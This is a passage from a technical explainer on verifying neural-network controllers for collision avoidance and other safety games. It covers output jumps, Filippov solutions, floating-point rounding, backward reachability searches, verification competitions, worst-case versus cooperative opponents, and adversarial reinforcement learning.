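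Polling once a second is therefore a small problem for this strategy, while a slow human response is a large one. The ACAS X specification assumes pilots take 5 seconds to respond to most advisories and 3 seconds for a strengthened one.

The model gives the ownship another signal that a real system may lack. The ownship can guess a limit on the intruder's acceleration that is lower than the worst case, c, and plan for that limit. If the intruder exceeds it, the ownship gets a new turn. To use this option, the ownship would have to detect the intruder's acceleration immediately, and ACAS X doesn't track acceleration. An ownship that always plans for c doesn't need the signal.

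### Where the output jumps

A ReLU network on its own has no jumps, because multiplication, addition and the relu function are all continuous. It also can't magnify a small change in its inputs without limit. Every such network N has a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, for which

|N(x) − N(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|

whatever the inputs x and y. If the network's output is an acceleration, the acceleration therefore changes gradually as the encounter develops.

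Collision avoidance networks usually produce scores instead, and the system picks the advisory with the highest score. Suppose that near equal altitude the score for descending is h and the score for climbing is −h, where h is the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship. Both scores are continuous, but the system advises descending if the intruder is an inch above the ownship and climbing if it is an inch below. If the pilot accelerates at g/4 in the advised direction, the two accelerations differ by g/2.

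Switching between networks causes further jumps. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined a system that advises unmanned aircraft to turn left or right. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. In one of the encounters they printed second by second, the advice changed twice in 76 seconds, from no turn to a weak right turn and later to a strong one. Each change came in the same second as a switch to a network for a shorter time.

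Angles can also jump. An intruder directly behind the ownship has a bearing of 180 degrees, which is the same direction as −180 degrees. If it drifts slightly to one side, the bearing the network receives jumps from one end of its range to the other. In another encounter, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the bearing wrapped round, and a near mid-air collision followed a few seconds later. Bak and Tran think the wrap was the likely cause. Giving the network the sine and cosine of the bearing instead would remove this jump, because both vary smoothly as the intruder passes behind.

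### Differential equations with jumps

When a controller acts continuously and its output has a Lipschitz constant, a standard theorem guarantees exactly one path from each state, provided the rest of the dynamics are equally well behaved. If the output jumps, there may be no path or several. A drone that flies left on the centre line of its corridor and right anywhere to the left of it has no path from the line. An ownship that climbs at a fixed rate when it is above the intruder, and descends at that rate when it is below, can go either way from exactly equal altitude. Both paths obey the rule at every later moment, so a safety proof has to cover both.

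The mathematician Aleksei Filippov dealt with missing solutions by widening the definition of a solution. Under his definition, the velocity at a jump can be any weighted average of the velocities prescribed nearby. The drone's rule prescribes 1 metre per second to the left on one side of the line and 1 metre per second to the right on the other, so on the line any velocity in between is allowed, including zero, which lets the drone stay where it is.

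This Filippov solution is the limit of faster and faster switching. A real drone that measures its position every tenth of a second would repeatedly fly 10 centimetres to the left and 10 centimetres back, which is called chattering. Measuring twice as often halves the width of the zigzag but makes the motors reverse twice as often.

Filippov's definition guarantees that a solution exists under mild conditions, but not that it is unique. It even adds solutions when the ownship is at the intruder's altitude. Level flight is an average of climbing and descending, so the ownship may now stay level for any length of time before it climbs or descends, possibly until the aircraft meet.

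The slightest disturbance would end that solution, but delays can produce similar behaviour. Julian and Kochenderfer analysed the VerticalCAS networks with a pilot who might follow any advisory from the last three seconds. If the intruder is slightly higher, the network's advice is to descend. A pilot who is still following an earlier advisory to climb then passes through the intruder's altitude, and the advice changes to a climb. If the pilot is now descending, they can pass back through that altitude and the advice can reverse again. With this delay, the analysis could no longer rule out a collision unless they added a rule that blocks a second reversal.

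In HorizontalCAS, their system for horizontal turns, an error of up to 5% in the intruder's position had a similar effect. In many positions the advice could be either a strong left turn or a strong right turn, which average to flying straight ahead, and the analysis couldn't rule out the advice alternating between them forever.

The proved strategy for climb rates also has a jump at v_lo. If the ownship applied it continuously, an intruder that accelerated upwards at almost g/8 could hold v at that limit. Just below it the ownship accelerates at 3g/8 and just above it at zero, so it would switch back and forth and spend about a third of the time accelerating. A gradual rule avoids this:

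a_o = a_lo + c − s·relu(v − v_lo) + s·relu(v − v_up)

s = (a_lo + 2c)/(v_up − v_lo)

The acceleration now falls steadily from a_lo + c at the lower limit to −c at the upper one, and a network needs only two ReLU units to compute it. This gradual rule also works without event detection. If the controller updates a_o every T seconds and holds it in between, v can rise by at most (a_lo + 2c)·T before the next update, so v stays between the limits if they are at least that far apart. With c close to g/8, the required gap is about 970 feet per minute for updates every second and 4,800 for updates every five seconds. The limits are usually far enough apart, since v_up is typically 10,000 feet per minute and the strongest advisory requires 2,500. The existing KeYmaera X proof covers only the event-triggered strategy, so the gradual rule would need its own proof.

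### Periodic decisions in a hybrid model

Holding each decision until the next one also removes the problem of missing or multiple solutions. Between decisions, the ownship's acceleration is constant and its path is a parabola. At each decision, the network only has to return a value for the current state, so it doesn't matter if it would return a very different value for a nearby state.

Hybrid models can represent this kind of control directly. If N is the network and T the longest time between decisions, the safety claim is

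[( a := N(state); t := 0; {motion, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T} )∗] safe

The variable t is a clock, and the condition after the & sign stops the motion by the time the clock reaches T. The opponent may stop it earlier, so a proof also covers irregular intervals. The bounded-time aircraft model and the envelope for the following car both contain such a clock.

These proofs therefore do apply to networks whose output jumps, although the jumps make the proofs harder. The network can give opposite advice in two almost identical encounters, which can then end in very different states, so a verification tool has to follow both. The proof must also cover the whole interval between decisions, because a collision can happen at any point in it.

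### Memory, randomness and rounding

A proof can treat a controller's memory as part of the state, as in VerticalCAS, whose state includes the previous advisory. The rest of the argument stays the same, but the number of states grows. To allow for a pilot delay of three seconds, Julian and Kochenderfer had to track the last three advisories, which have up to 9³ = 729 combinations for each position of the aircraft. A recurrent network that carries 100 numbers from one decision to the next would add 100 continuous variables to the state.

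Memory of the previous advice can itself cause switching. In one of Bak and Tran's encounters, the advice alternated every second between a strong and a weak right turn for four seconds, because the network used after a weak turn output a strong one and the network used after a strong turn output a weak one. This alternation looks like a slow form of chattering, with its rate set by the interval between decisions.

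Some policies choose their actions at random. A worst-case proof treats these choices as if the opponent made them, so every action the policy might choose must be safe. This requirement is strict, but small chances add up. A policy that makes a fatal choice once in 1,000 decisions has about a 4% chance of making one during an encounter with 40 decisions.

Rounding creates a different mismatch between a proof and the computer running the network. Most proofs about networks assume real numbers, while computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in double precision, where 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 equals 1. Parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order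 each time, so a network may give slightly different outputs for the same input.

Szász and colleagues proved that a verification method can correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic and still be wrong about the deployed network. They also built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but badly on particular hardware or software. They define a deployed network's output as the set of all values that could occur, which treats random rounding in the same way as a random policy.

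For networks that nobody has tampered with, the practical effect seems to be small. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a program that certifies that no change smaller than a given size can alter an image's classification. Other researchers had formally verified the program, but only for networks that compute with real numbers. Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, but these involved changes of between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search of the certified test images found none at the sizes people normally use, between 0.14 and 0.3.

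Murray got a different result after altering the weights. Adding a million to each unit in one layer and cancelling the effect in the next hardly changes the network in exact arithmetic, but makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. One altered network still classified 98.33% of its test images correctly, yet at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. The other two networks had at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

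Ordinary rounding hardly matters when a controller's output is an acceleration. An error of one part in a million in an acceleration of 3g/8 moves the aircraft by less than a ten-thousandth of an inch in a second. But if the controller chooses between advisories by score and two scores are nearly equal, an equally small error in a score can replace a climb with a descent. A careful check would therefore require both advisories to be safe whenever rounding could change their order.

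Murray used a similar margin to repair the certification of images. No Lipschitz constant can describe a floating-point network, because rounding can make its outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed step, however close the inputs are. Murray's program uses the Lipschitz constant of the network in exact arithmetic and adds a separate bound on the rounding error. It takes milliseconds per image, which suggests that this gap is among those that take less computation to close.

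### Searching backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the 45 networks for unmanned aircraft, each with six layers of 50 units, avoid collisions. Their assumptions favour the networks. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory immediately and exactly. The ownship turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or flies straight if there is no advisory.

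The method starts from the collisions. Bak and Tran divided all possible near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million groups according to the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft, the previous advisory, and whether the aircraft were changing their vertical separation. For each group, the program does the following:

1. It runs the motion backwards for one second to find the states from which the last advisory would have led to the collision.
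2. It keeps only those states in which the networks would really have given that advisory.
3. It repeats both steps until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the range at which the system starts to give advice.

If no states remain for any group, the system is safe. If the program gets back to the starting range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

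To make the second step manageable, Bak and Tran rounded the state before passing it to the network, at first to 500 feet for positions, 100 feet per second for speeds and 1.5 degrees for headings. The network then has only finitely many inputs, and the program can run it on each of them. The quantised controller's output jumps at the edge of every rounding cell, but this causes no difficulty because the controller acts only once a second. The method also works for networks of any size or design.

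The program usually found a collision within a minute. Rounding might have caused these collisions, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, an ownship flying at 114 feet per second had already moved clear of the path of an intruder approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second. Following the networks' advice, the ownship then turned right for 54 seconds, back into the intruder's path. The aircraft would not have collided if the networks had given no advice.

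Since many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran repeated the analysis with a faster ownship. For speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and with finer rounding, they proved the quantised system safe in 32 minutes. When they extended the range down to 950, they found another collision under the original networks, at an ownship speed of 964 feet per second.

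The positive result is therefore narrow. 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, which is faster than an airliner cruises. The proof also covers only the quantised system, although a manufacturer could build that system by rounding the inputs of the real one. The proof checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, they cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. These limits don't affect the collisions they found.

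They also tested how well random simulation would have found collisions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each, drawing the speeds and angles evenly from the whole operating range. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained 17.07 collisions on average. When their vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million encounters. A developer who ran a single batch with changing vertical separation would have a 93% chance of seeing no collisions.

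The simulations also missed the more surprising failures, which were collisions at high ownship speeds. In level encounters, the fastest ownship that collided in simulation was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882. When vertical separation was changing, the fastest in simulation was flying at 343 feet per second, and the backward search found a collision at 964.

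The networks came from an early prototype, so the result doesn't show that the current ACAS X is unsafe. An earlier evaluation of the same compressed networks, with realistic sensor errors and manoeuvres, estimated the risk of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. That figure doesn't distinguish failures caused by bad measurements from failures of the policy itself. The collisions Bak and Tran found are failures of the policy, because nothing else in their model could go wrong.

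### Safety proofs for simpler networks

Julian and Kochenderfer had obtained better results in 2019 with smaller systems. For VerticalCAS, they divided the states into 653,600 cells. They used a verification tool to list every advisory that the networks might give anywhere in each cell, and assumed that any of these was possible throughout the cell. A cell that contains a jump has more than one advisory. Starting from 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, a program computed which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. None of these cells contained a collision, so no collision can occur later either.

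The analysis took 5.5 hours of processor time. If pilots respond to an advisory to climb by accelerating at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart in altitude when they lose horizontal separation. If the acceleration may differ from this by up to 5 feet per second squared in either direction, the proof still holds, but the guaranteed separation falls to 101 feet. This calculation also covers only whole seconds, but that limitation matters less here than in Bak and Tran's analysis because the altitude difference can dip by only about 2 feet between two checks.

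This doesn't contradict the finding by Teuber and colleagues that six of the eight VerticalCAS networks they tested were unsafe, because they tested larger networks, allowed faster climbs and descents, and searched every state from which some advisory was still safe. Julian and Kochenderfer considered only states that can arise when their networks have been giving advice from the start. A network can be safe in those states and still give bad advice in others, which matters if a pilot ignores an advisory or an intruder appears late. Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis does allow for intruders that appear from far above or below, but only if they then fly level.

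The results for HorizontalCAS were more fragile. With the ownship flying at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185 in a straight line, the networks keep the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart. The proof failed once the turn rates could deviate even slightly from their assumed values. Networks trained to alert more readily passed with deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second, but they also issued more alerts. The proof also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because small overestimates of the intruder's movements added up until it seemed able to catch the ownship.

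Preparing the HorizontalCAS analysis for this one pair of speeds took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran later proved the quantised version of their larger networks safe at the same two speeds in about a minute. They found the collisions only because their method was fast enough to cover the other speeds too.

### Closed-loop verification competitions

Researchers compare tools for closed-loop verification in an annual competition. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Four tools attempted 12 problems, most of which had a time limit. For instance, a car must keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that it does, each taking about 3 seconds or less.

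Whether a network passes verification can depend on whether it acts continuously or at intervals. In one problem, a network has to bring a leaning pendulum closer to upright within half a second and keep it there for another half. Three tools proved that it succeeds if it updates the torque every twentieth of a second. The fourth tool, immrax, can only analyse networks that act continuously, and it found a starting position from which the same network fails. Continuous control is therefore not always a cautious approximation of periodic control, and a proof for one doesn't carry over to the other.

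Frequent decisions also make verification harder, because each one adds a little to the overestimate of where the system might be. To balance a pole on a moving cart, the network acts every 0.02 seconds for up to 10 seconds, or up to 500 times. Only the tool CORA produced a proof, and only for starting ranges 40% as wide as the original ones.

The competition includes VerticalCAS, a system that switches between networks. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach directly supports this switching, so both teams wrote special programs for it. A third tool, CROWN-Reach, checks at each step that only one advisory can have the highest score, so its calculation avoids the jumps.

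In this problem, the ownship starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending towards it, with 25 seconds left until horizontal separation is lost. The ownship has to stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for the next 10 seconds. If the pilot responds with average strength, the networks pass for initial descents of 1,170 and 1,350 feet per minute and fail for 1,530 and 1,710. If the pilot responds as weakly as the rules allow, they pass only for the slowest descent.

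None of these failures is a near mid-air collision, because the aircraft still have at least 15 seconds to separate again. In the two fastest descents, there are also some starting positions from which any network would fail. An ownship that starts 129 feet above the intruder would be less than 100 feet above it after two seconds even if it pulled up at g/3, the strongest response the problem allows.

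The four tools reached essentially the same verdicts as in 2025, although JuliaReach was about three times as fast on some problems. A spacecraft docking problem with a simple controller remained unsolved because its safety condition is nonlinear. None of the networks had more than a thousand units or five hidden layers, and Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation. The repeated interaction between the network and the system it controls makes these problems difficult.

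## Which behaviours of the opponent a guarantee covers

A worst-case guarantee holds against every opponent behaviour in a specified set. In the basic aircraft game, this set contains every vertical acceleration below c, combined with a constant closing speed. Enlarging the set strengthens the guarantee, but the guarantee then holds from fewer starting states, and sometimes from none.

A small increase in the opponent's top speed can remove a safety guarantee, as a chase along a straight track shows. The runner moves at up to 3 metres per second and loses if the pursuer comes within 1 metre. If the pursuer is also limited to 3 metres per second, the runner can stay safe forever from any starting gap of more than 1 metre. If the pursuer's limit is 3.1 metres per second, no starting gap is enough to keep the runner safe forever, and a pursuer at full speed cuts a 21-metre lead to 1 metre in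 200 seconds.

The aircraft theorem excludes such opponents by requiring a_max ≥ a_lo + c. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that the ownship could look up c by the intruder's aircraft type. That works for an airliner that identifies itself correctly, but c would be a guess for an unknown drone.

### An intruder that changes its closing speed

In a separate model, Cleaveland and colleagues let the intruder vary the closing speed r_v instead of its altitude. It can choose any value from 0 to a maximum v_max, as often as it likes, while the ownship can only climb or descend. An advisory to climb is then safe if

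for every t ≥ 0 and every r_v from 0 to v_max: |r − r_v·t| > 500 or h_n(t) − h > 100

where h_n is the lowest path that complies with the advisory. The condition tests only constant closing speeds, but this is enough. However the intruder varies its speed, the average up to time t lies between 0 and v_max, and flying at that average would have brought it to the same place.

Suppose the aircraft start at the same altitude, v_max is 800 feet per second, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The minimum starting distance is about 4,940 feet, the same as for an intruder that always closes at v_max. This minimum applies even if the intruder is currently closing at 400 feet per second, although 2,720 feet would be enough if it kept that speed.

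A slow approach can also be more dangerous than a fast one. Suppose the ownship is 300 feet above the intruder and 5,000 feet away, with the advisory "do not descend at more than 500 feet per minute". An intruder that closes steadily at 800 feet per second is 500 feet beyond the ownship after about 7 seconds. But the advisory allows the ownship to descend 200 feet in 24 seconds, which would leave it only 100 feet above the intruder's altitude. An intruder that slowed its approach could be directly underneath at that moment, so the advisory fails the test.

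The closing speed can never be negative, so the intruder can't turn back to chase the ownship or spiral up towards it. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore call the intruder "not fully adversarial". Once the intruder is more than 500 feet past the ownship, the ownship can safely descend through the intruder's altitude, but this might not be safe if a real aircraft turned round. The model also allows the intruder too much freedom in changing speed, since its closing speed can jump instantly from 0 to 800 feet per second.

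None of the seven theorems covers an intruder that manoeuvres both vertically and horizontally in the same encounter. The horizontal theorem also applies only to advisories that are safe forever, and Cleaveland and colleagues leave extending it to safeable advisories for future work.

If v_max is too low, the guarantee can fail by a small margin. In the first example, an intruder closing at 900 feet per second from 4,940 feet comes within 500 feet horizontally after 4.9 seconds. The ownship is then only about 85 feet above it.

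### Guessing the intruder's limit

The models with time-limited and safeable advisories let the ownship work with an estimate c_o of the intruder's limit. After the advisory, each round continues as follows:

(c_o := ∗; ?(c_o ≥ 0))^d; (a_o := ∗; ?(−a_max ≤ a_o ≤ a_max))^d; ( a_i := ∗; ?(−c_o < a_i < c_o); motion )∗

The ownship chooses the estimate c_o and then its own acceleration a_o. To use an acceleration a_i outside the estimate, the intruder has to wait until the ownship has had another turn and can revise c_o. Cleaveland and colleagues describe several ways to use this rule. The ownship can set c_o to the worst case c, which requires no communication. It can plan for gentler manoeuvres by the intruder and react when the intruder exceeds them. The pilots can also agree on a limit, or the ownship can announce one that the intruder has to respect.

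The model checks the intruder's acceleration before the aircraft move, so no time passes while the estimate is wrong. Real aircraft would travel some distance before the ownship detected the error. Suppose the aircraft are closing at 800 feet per second and the ownship has planned for the intruder to climb at g/16, but it climbs at g/8. If the ownship takes 2 seconds to detect the error and correct its own acceleration, it reaches 100 feet of separation about 0.4 seconds late. That adds about 300 feet to the minimum starting distance.

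The rule also lets the ownship choose an estimate of zero. No acceleration then passes the intruder's test, the aircraft never move, and the ownship wins without doing anything. The guarantee in the published proof doesn't depend on this loophole, because the proof's strategy always sets c_o = c. But because of that choice, the proof also doesn't show that planning for a lower limit is safe.

### Random wind and worst-case wind

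The airship game from *Differential Hybrid Games* shows how the result depends on the opponent's strength. The airship's position x changes at the rate

x′ = v + p·y + r·z

In this equation, v is the prevailing wind, p the speed the propeller can produce, and r the strongest possible turbulence. The airship chooses y and the opponent chooses z. Both are arrows of length at most 1, so each player picks a direction and how much of its strength to use. If the wind has strength 1 and the turbulence ½, there are three cases:

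| Propeller speed | What the airship can do |
|---|---|
| Below ½ | It has no control, because turbulence can cancel the propeller and push further |
| Between ½ and 1½ | It can avoid the obstacle if it starts outside a wedge on the upwind side |
| Above 1½ | It can avoid the obstacle from any starting point outside it |

In the middle case, with a propeller speed of ¾, the best direction is at right angles to the nearest edge of the wedge. The propeller moves the airship away from the edge at ¾, while the worst turbulence pushes it back at ½ and the wind at ¼. These rates cancel, so the airship never enters the wedge. The propeller has no spare speed, though, so at the edge a gust slightly stronger than the model allows could push the airship in.

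Teuber and colleagues trained a neural network to fly the airship for 1.4 million steps, with the turbulence drawn at random. It then flew 30,000 steps without a crash. They expected it to be safe or nearly so, but verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The search took 4.1 hours and confirmed concrete counterexamples in 72 regions. They call the network "provably unsafe" in the main text, but in the appendix they describe the full set of regions only as potentially unsafe.

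The test flights missed the problem because the dangerous sequences of turbulence were extremely rare. For example, if turbulence is equally likely to push towards the obstacle or away from it at each step, the probability of twenty pushes in a row towards it is about one in a million. A test of 30,000 steps then has only a 1.4% chance of including such a run, whereas a worst-case opponent can produce one every time.

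Real turbulence doesn't deliberately push towards obstacles, so the network might fly for a long time without an accident. The low crash rate is useful evidence of safety if the wind in service resembles the wind in training. It is weak evidence for a place where gusts last longer, and no evidence of safety against an opponent that looks for the network's weaknesses.

### An opponent that falsifies measurements

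In all these games, the opponent acts on the physical state and the controller observes the result correctly. An attacker could instead falsify what the controller observes, for instance by transmitting a false altitude. The aircraft game excludes this attacker because the ownship can base its choice on the true state.

Suppose the ownship receives a measurement m of the intruder's relative altitude h, and the attacker can shift it by up to e feet. It may seem enough to add the attacker's move to the game:

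m := ∗; ?(|m − h| ≤ e)

But this changes nothing, because players in differential game logic have perfect information. The ownship's strategy can ignore m and use h, so the formula remains true however large e is. To represent the attack, the free choice of acceleration must be replaced by a rule N that receives only the measurement:

[( m := ∗; ?(|m − h| ≤ e); a_o := N(m); motion )∗] safe

The question is then whether a single rule N makes this formula true. N has to choose the same action in any two states that can produce the same measurement, even if the two states require different actions.

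For example, suppose two aircraft are 4,900 feet apart and closing at 800 feet per second, with no relative climb. The measured altitude difference is zero but may be wrong by 25 feet. If the intruder is really 25 feet above, the ownship can safely descend at 1,500 feet per minute. If it is 25 feet below, the ownship can safely climb at that rate. But the measurement can't distinguish the two cases, and after a wrong choice the ownship must move 125 feet vertically instead of 75. At an acceleration of g/4 this takes about 5.6 seconds, but the aircraft will be within 500 feet of each other horizontally after 5.5. So no single action wins in both states, even though each state has a winning action.

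A rule that works against every movement the opponent is permitted may also fail because of a small measurement error. Flying at u = −x keeps the drone within 1 metre of the corridor's centre line when it measures its position correctly. But if the attacker makes the drone appear 1 centimetre further left than it is, while the wind blows steadily to the right at full strength, the drone steers back slightly too weakly and crosses the limit after about 4.6 seconds.

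A steeper rule solves this problem. If the drone flies at u = −2m, up to its maximum speed, it steers back at full speed once the measured distance from the centre line reaches half a metre, so it tolerates any error of less than half a metre. Even steeper rules tolerate errors close to 1 metre. With errors of 1 metre, the attacker can report "on the centre line" for as long as the drone is in the corridor. The drone then can't tell where in the corridor it is, and it loses within a second, whatever rule it follows.

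Existing guarantees, such as those in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, cover sensor errors up to a known limit. A network with such errors in its measurements can be checked in a similar way to one with perfect sensors, but the verification tool has to show that the action chosen for each measurement is safe in every state that could have produced that measurement.

This approach fails if the attacker can replace the measurement entirely. A fabricated intruder could make the ownship climb into the path of a real one, and no margin around the false position would help. The remaining defence is a second source of information that the attacker doesn't control, such as radar. The proof would then depend on a limit on how many sources can be false at once.

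### Whether worst-case opponents cause too much caution

The main objection to worst-case guarantees is that they make ordinary operation worse to protect against behaviour that hardly ever occurs. Butte and Platzer (2025), in *Semi-Competitive Differential Game Logic*, point out that the pilot of the other aircraft doesn't want a collision. They say that assuming the opposite gives results that are safe but "unnecessarily conservative". Too much caution can also reduce safety because, as Cleaveland and colleagues note, pilots who receive too many advisories may start to ignore them.

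How much caution the worst case requires depends on which of the intruder's limits is raised. A higher limit on the intruder's closing speed requires the ownship to act earlier. A higher limit on the intruder's vertical acceleration leaves the safe region of the basic game unchanged, but the ownship has to climb harder. Passengers would notice the harder climb, but there would be no additional alarms.

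A worst-case guarantee also doesn't require the ownship to treat every intruder as hostile from the moment it appears. If two aircraft are at the same altitude and closing at 800 feet per second, a system that decides once a second can wait until they are about 5,740 feet apart before issuing an alert. They will still be 4,940 feet apart at the next decision. Delays and measurement errors increase the distance at which the system must act, but most aircraft never come that close.

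The objection is more serious when close encounters are normal, as in dense traffic. Cars in adjacent lanes pass within a few feet of each other, and no driver could overtake if they had to be safe against the other car swerving at any moment. A useful guarantee for such traffic has to exclude some behaviour that is physically possible.

### Opponents that share a goal

Butte and Platzer make assumptions about what the opponent wants instead of limiting how it can move. Each player has its own goal, knows the other's, and behaves semi-competitively. A player who can win does so and, if there is a choice, picks an option that lets the other player win too, but a player who can't win doesn't help the other.

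In their example, two crews are stocking their aircraft. One needs exactly 3 litres of orange juice, the other needs exactly 5 litres of tomato juice, and each controls the juice the other needs. Neither crew can guarantee success against an opponent, but semi-competitive crews give each other the right amounts and both win.

Butte and Platzer proved that a player can win a semi-competitive game in exactly two situations. Either the player could win against a hostile opponent, or one person making all the choices could achieve both players' goals together. For two pilots who both want to avoid a collision, the second situation means that one pilot flying both aircraft could avoid it.

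This makes a considerable difference to the worked example. Suppose the ownship can accelerate vertically at 3g/8 and the intruder at g/8, and they start at the same altitude, closing at 800 feet per second. If both accelerate upwards throughout, they must start about 4,490 feet apart. If the intruder accelerates downwards instead, 3,320 feet is enough.

Wrongly assuming that the intruder will cooperate is dangerous, because the guarantee can fail even if the intruder isn't hostile. From 3,400 feet, the pilots avoid a near mid-air collision if they cooperate. If the intruder stays level instead, the ownship is only 79 feet above it when they come within 500 feet horizontally. If the intruder climbs, the separation is 53 feet.

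A shared goal is not enough to prevent a collision. Both crews at Überlingen wanted to avoid one, and one person controlling both aircraft could have prevented it. Either aircraft could have climbed while the other descended, but the crews didn't coordinate on which would do so. This failure can't happen in the logic, because the players take turns and see each other's choices. Butte and Platzer acknowledge that misunderstandings can still cause crashes, and they leave players who fail to cooperate for future work.

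The three-player logic in Butte (2026) can specify which players have to cooperate. Players in a coalition work together to achieve all their goals, while players outside it may act as adversarially as possible. One type of formula is true if at least one of the listed coalitions can win, and another is true if all of them can.

A filling station has 5 litres of fuel left, and a car driver and a motorcyclist each need all 5. The driver can win in a coalition with the attendant. Alone, the driver may lose, because the attendant might serve the motorcyclist. A coalition of all three can't win, because it can't satisfy both customers. So at least one coalition that includes the driver can win, but not every such coalition can.

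For aircraft, a similar formula could state that two coordinated aircraft can avoid a third whatever it does. This assumes less than universal cooperation and may be realistic if the two exchange data. If their link fails, the guarantee no longer applies. The ownship is then safe only if it can also win in a coalition of one, which is the original worst-case claim.

### Limits inferred from behaviour

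Engineers could also infer the limit from observed behaviour, just as the disturbance sets of learned models come from data. Suppose no intruder accelerated vertically at more than g/16 in 1,000 recorded encounters. If future encounters come from the same population, one can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of intruders will exceed that value. A proof that uses g/16 as its limit holds in the worst case for intruders that stay within the limit but does not cover the rest, so the overall guarantee is probabilistic.

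The statistics are reliable only if the opponent doesn't change its behaviour in response to the guarantee. An attacker could fly gently until the ownship relied on a low limit, then manoeuvre sharply at close range. New types of aircraft could also make the old records misleading.

A system can plan for the behaviour it expects but only take actions after which it could still avoid an intruder manoeuvring at the physical limit. If its estimate is wrong, it then has to manoeuvre harder, but it doesn't collide. This protection also brings back the caution that the estimate was supposed to remove. If the physical limit is g/8 and the aircraft in the worked example are about to come within 4,940 feet of each other, the ownship has to accelerate at 3g/8, however gently the intruder has flown so far.

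## Training the opponent and learning the solution of the game

Mitchell and colleagues solved a safety game for two aircraft on a grid, but nobody can do this for a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, because even ten grid points per variable would require 10³⁶ points. Reinforcement learning instead uses neural networks, which learn the value function and both players' strategies by playing the game many times in a simulator. Controllers trained this way often do well in tests, but the opponent in these tests was usually also trained, and a stronger one may exist.

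### The Isaacs equation one step at a time

Simulators advance in steps, so researchers replace the continuous-time Isaacs equation with one that compares each state with the next. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }

Here g(x) is the safety margin in state x, and f(x, u, d) is the next state if the controller chooses u and the opponent chooses d. The value V(x) can't exceed the current margin or the best value the controller can guarantee one step later. A negative margin means failure, so the controller can stay safe forever from exactly the states where V(x) ≥ 0.

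A drone in a corridor of seven cells, numbered −3 to 3, is small enough to solve by hand. The two end cells are walls, and the margin is g(x) = 2 − |x|. Every second, the drone stays put or moves one cell, and the wind then pushes it by up to one cell in either direction. If the drone starts the second in cell 1 or 2, a fan can also push it two cells to the right. The calculation starts with V = g and applies the equation to every cell until the values settle:

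| Cell | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| After one round | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| After two rounds | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first round, cell 2 becomes unsafe. The drone's best move there is to cell 1, but the fan can then push it into the wall. In the second round, cell 1 becomes unsafe too, because the drone can move to cell 0 and the fan can then push it to cell 2. A third round changes nothing. The drone can therefore stay safe forever in cells −2, −1 and 0 if it chooses the right moves. In cell 0 it has to move left, because a gust could push it into cell 1 if it hovered.

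The order of moves matters in this game. If the drone could see each gust before moving, it could cancel any push of one cell, and the value of cell 0 would be 2 instead of 0. The Isaacs condition holds in the continuous-time version, so the opponent's advantage here comes from the long time steps.

Learning methods usually store a score for each combination of state and actions:

Q(x, u, d) = min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }

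In cell 0, the worst-case score is 0 for moving left and −1 for hovering or moving right. Anyone who has these scores can choose a safe action without knowing the equations of motion.

### Three networks that learn from each other

When there are too many states for a table, a network called the safety critic learns Q from simulated play. After each step, training moves the critic's output towards a target such as

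(1 − γ)·g(x) + γ·min{ g(x), Q(x′, u′, d′) }

where x′ is the next state and u′ and d′ are the players' next actions. A factor γ below 1 makes repeated updates converge, but if it is too low it hides failures that lie further ahead. With γ = 0.9, cell 1 of the corridor would have a value of −0.71. With γ = 0.5 its value would be +0.25, and the critic would count a losing cell as safe.

Two more networks, the controller and the disturbance policy, choose the actions. The controller learns to raise the critic's score. The disturbance policy receives the controller's action before choosing its own, and learns to lower the score. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac introduced this arrangement for robot safety in 2023 and called it ISAACS.

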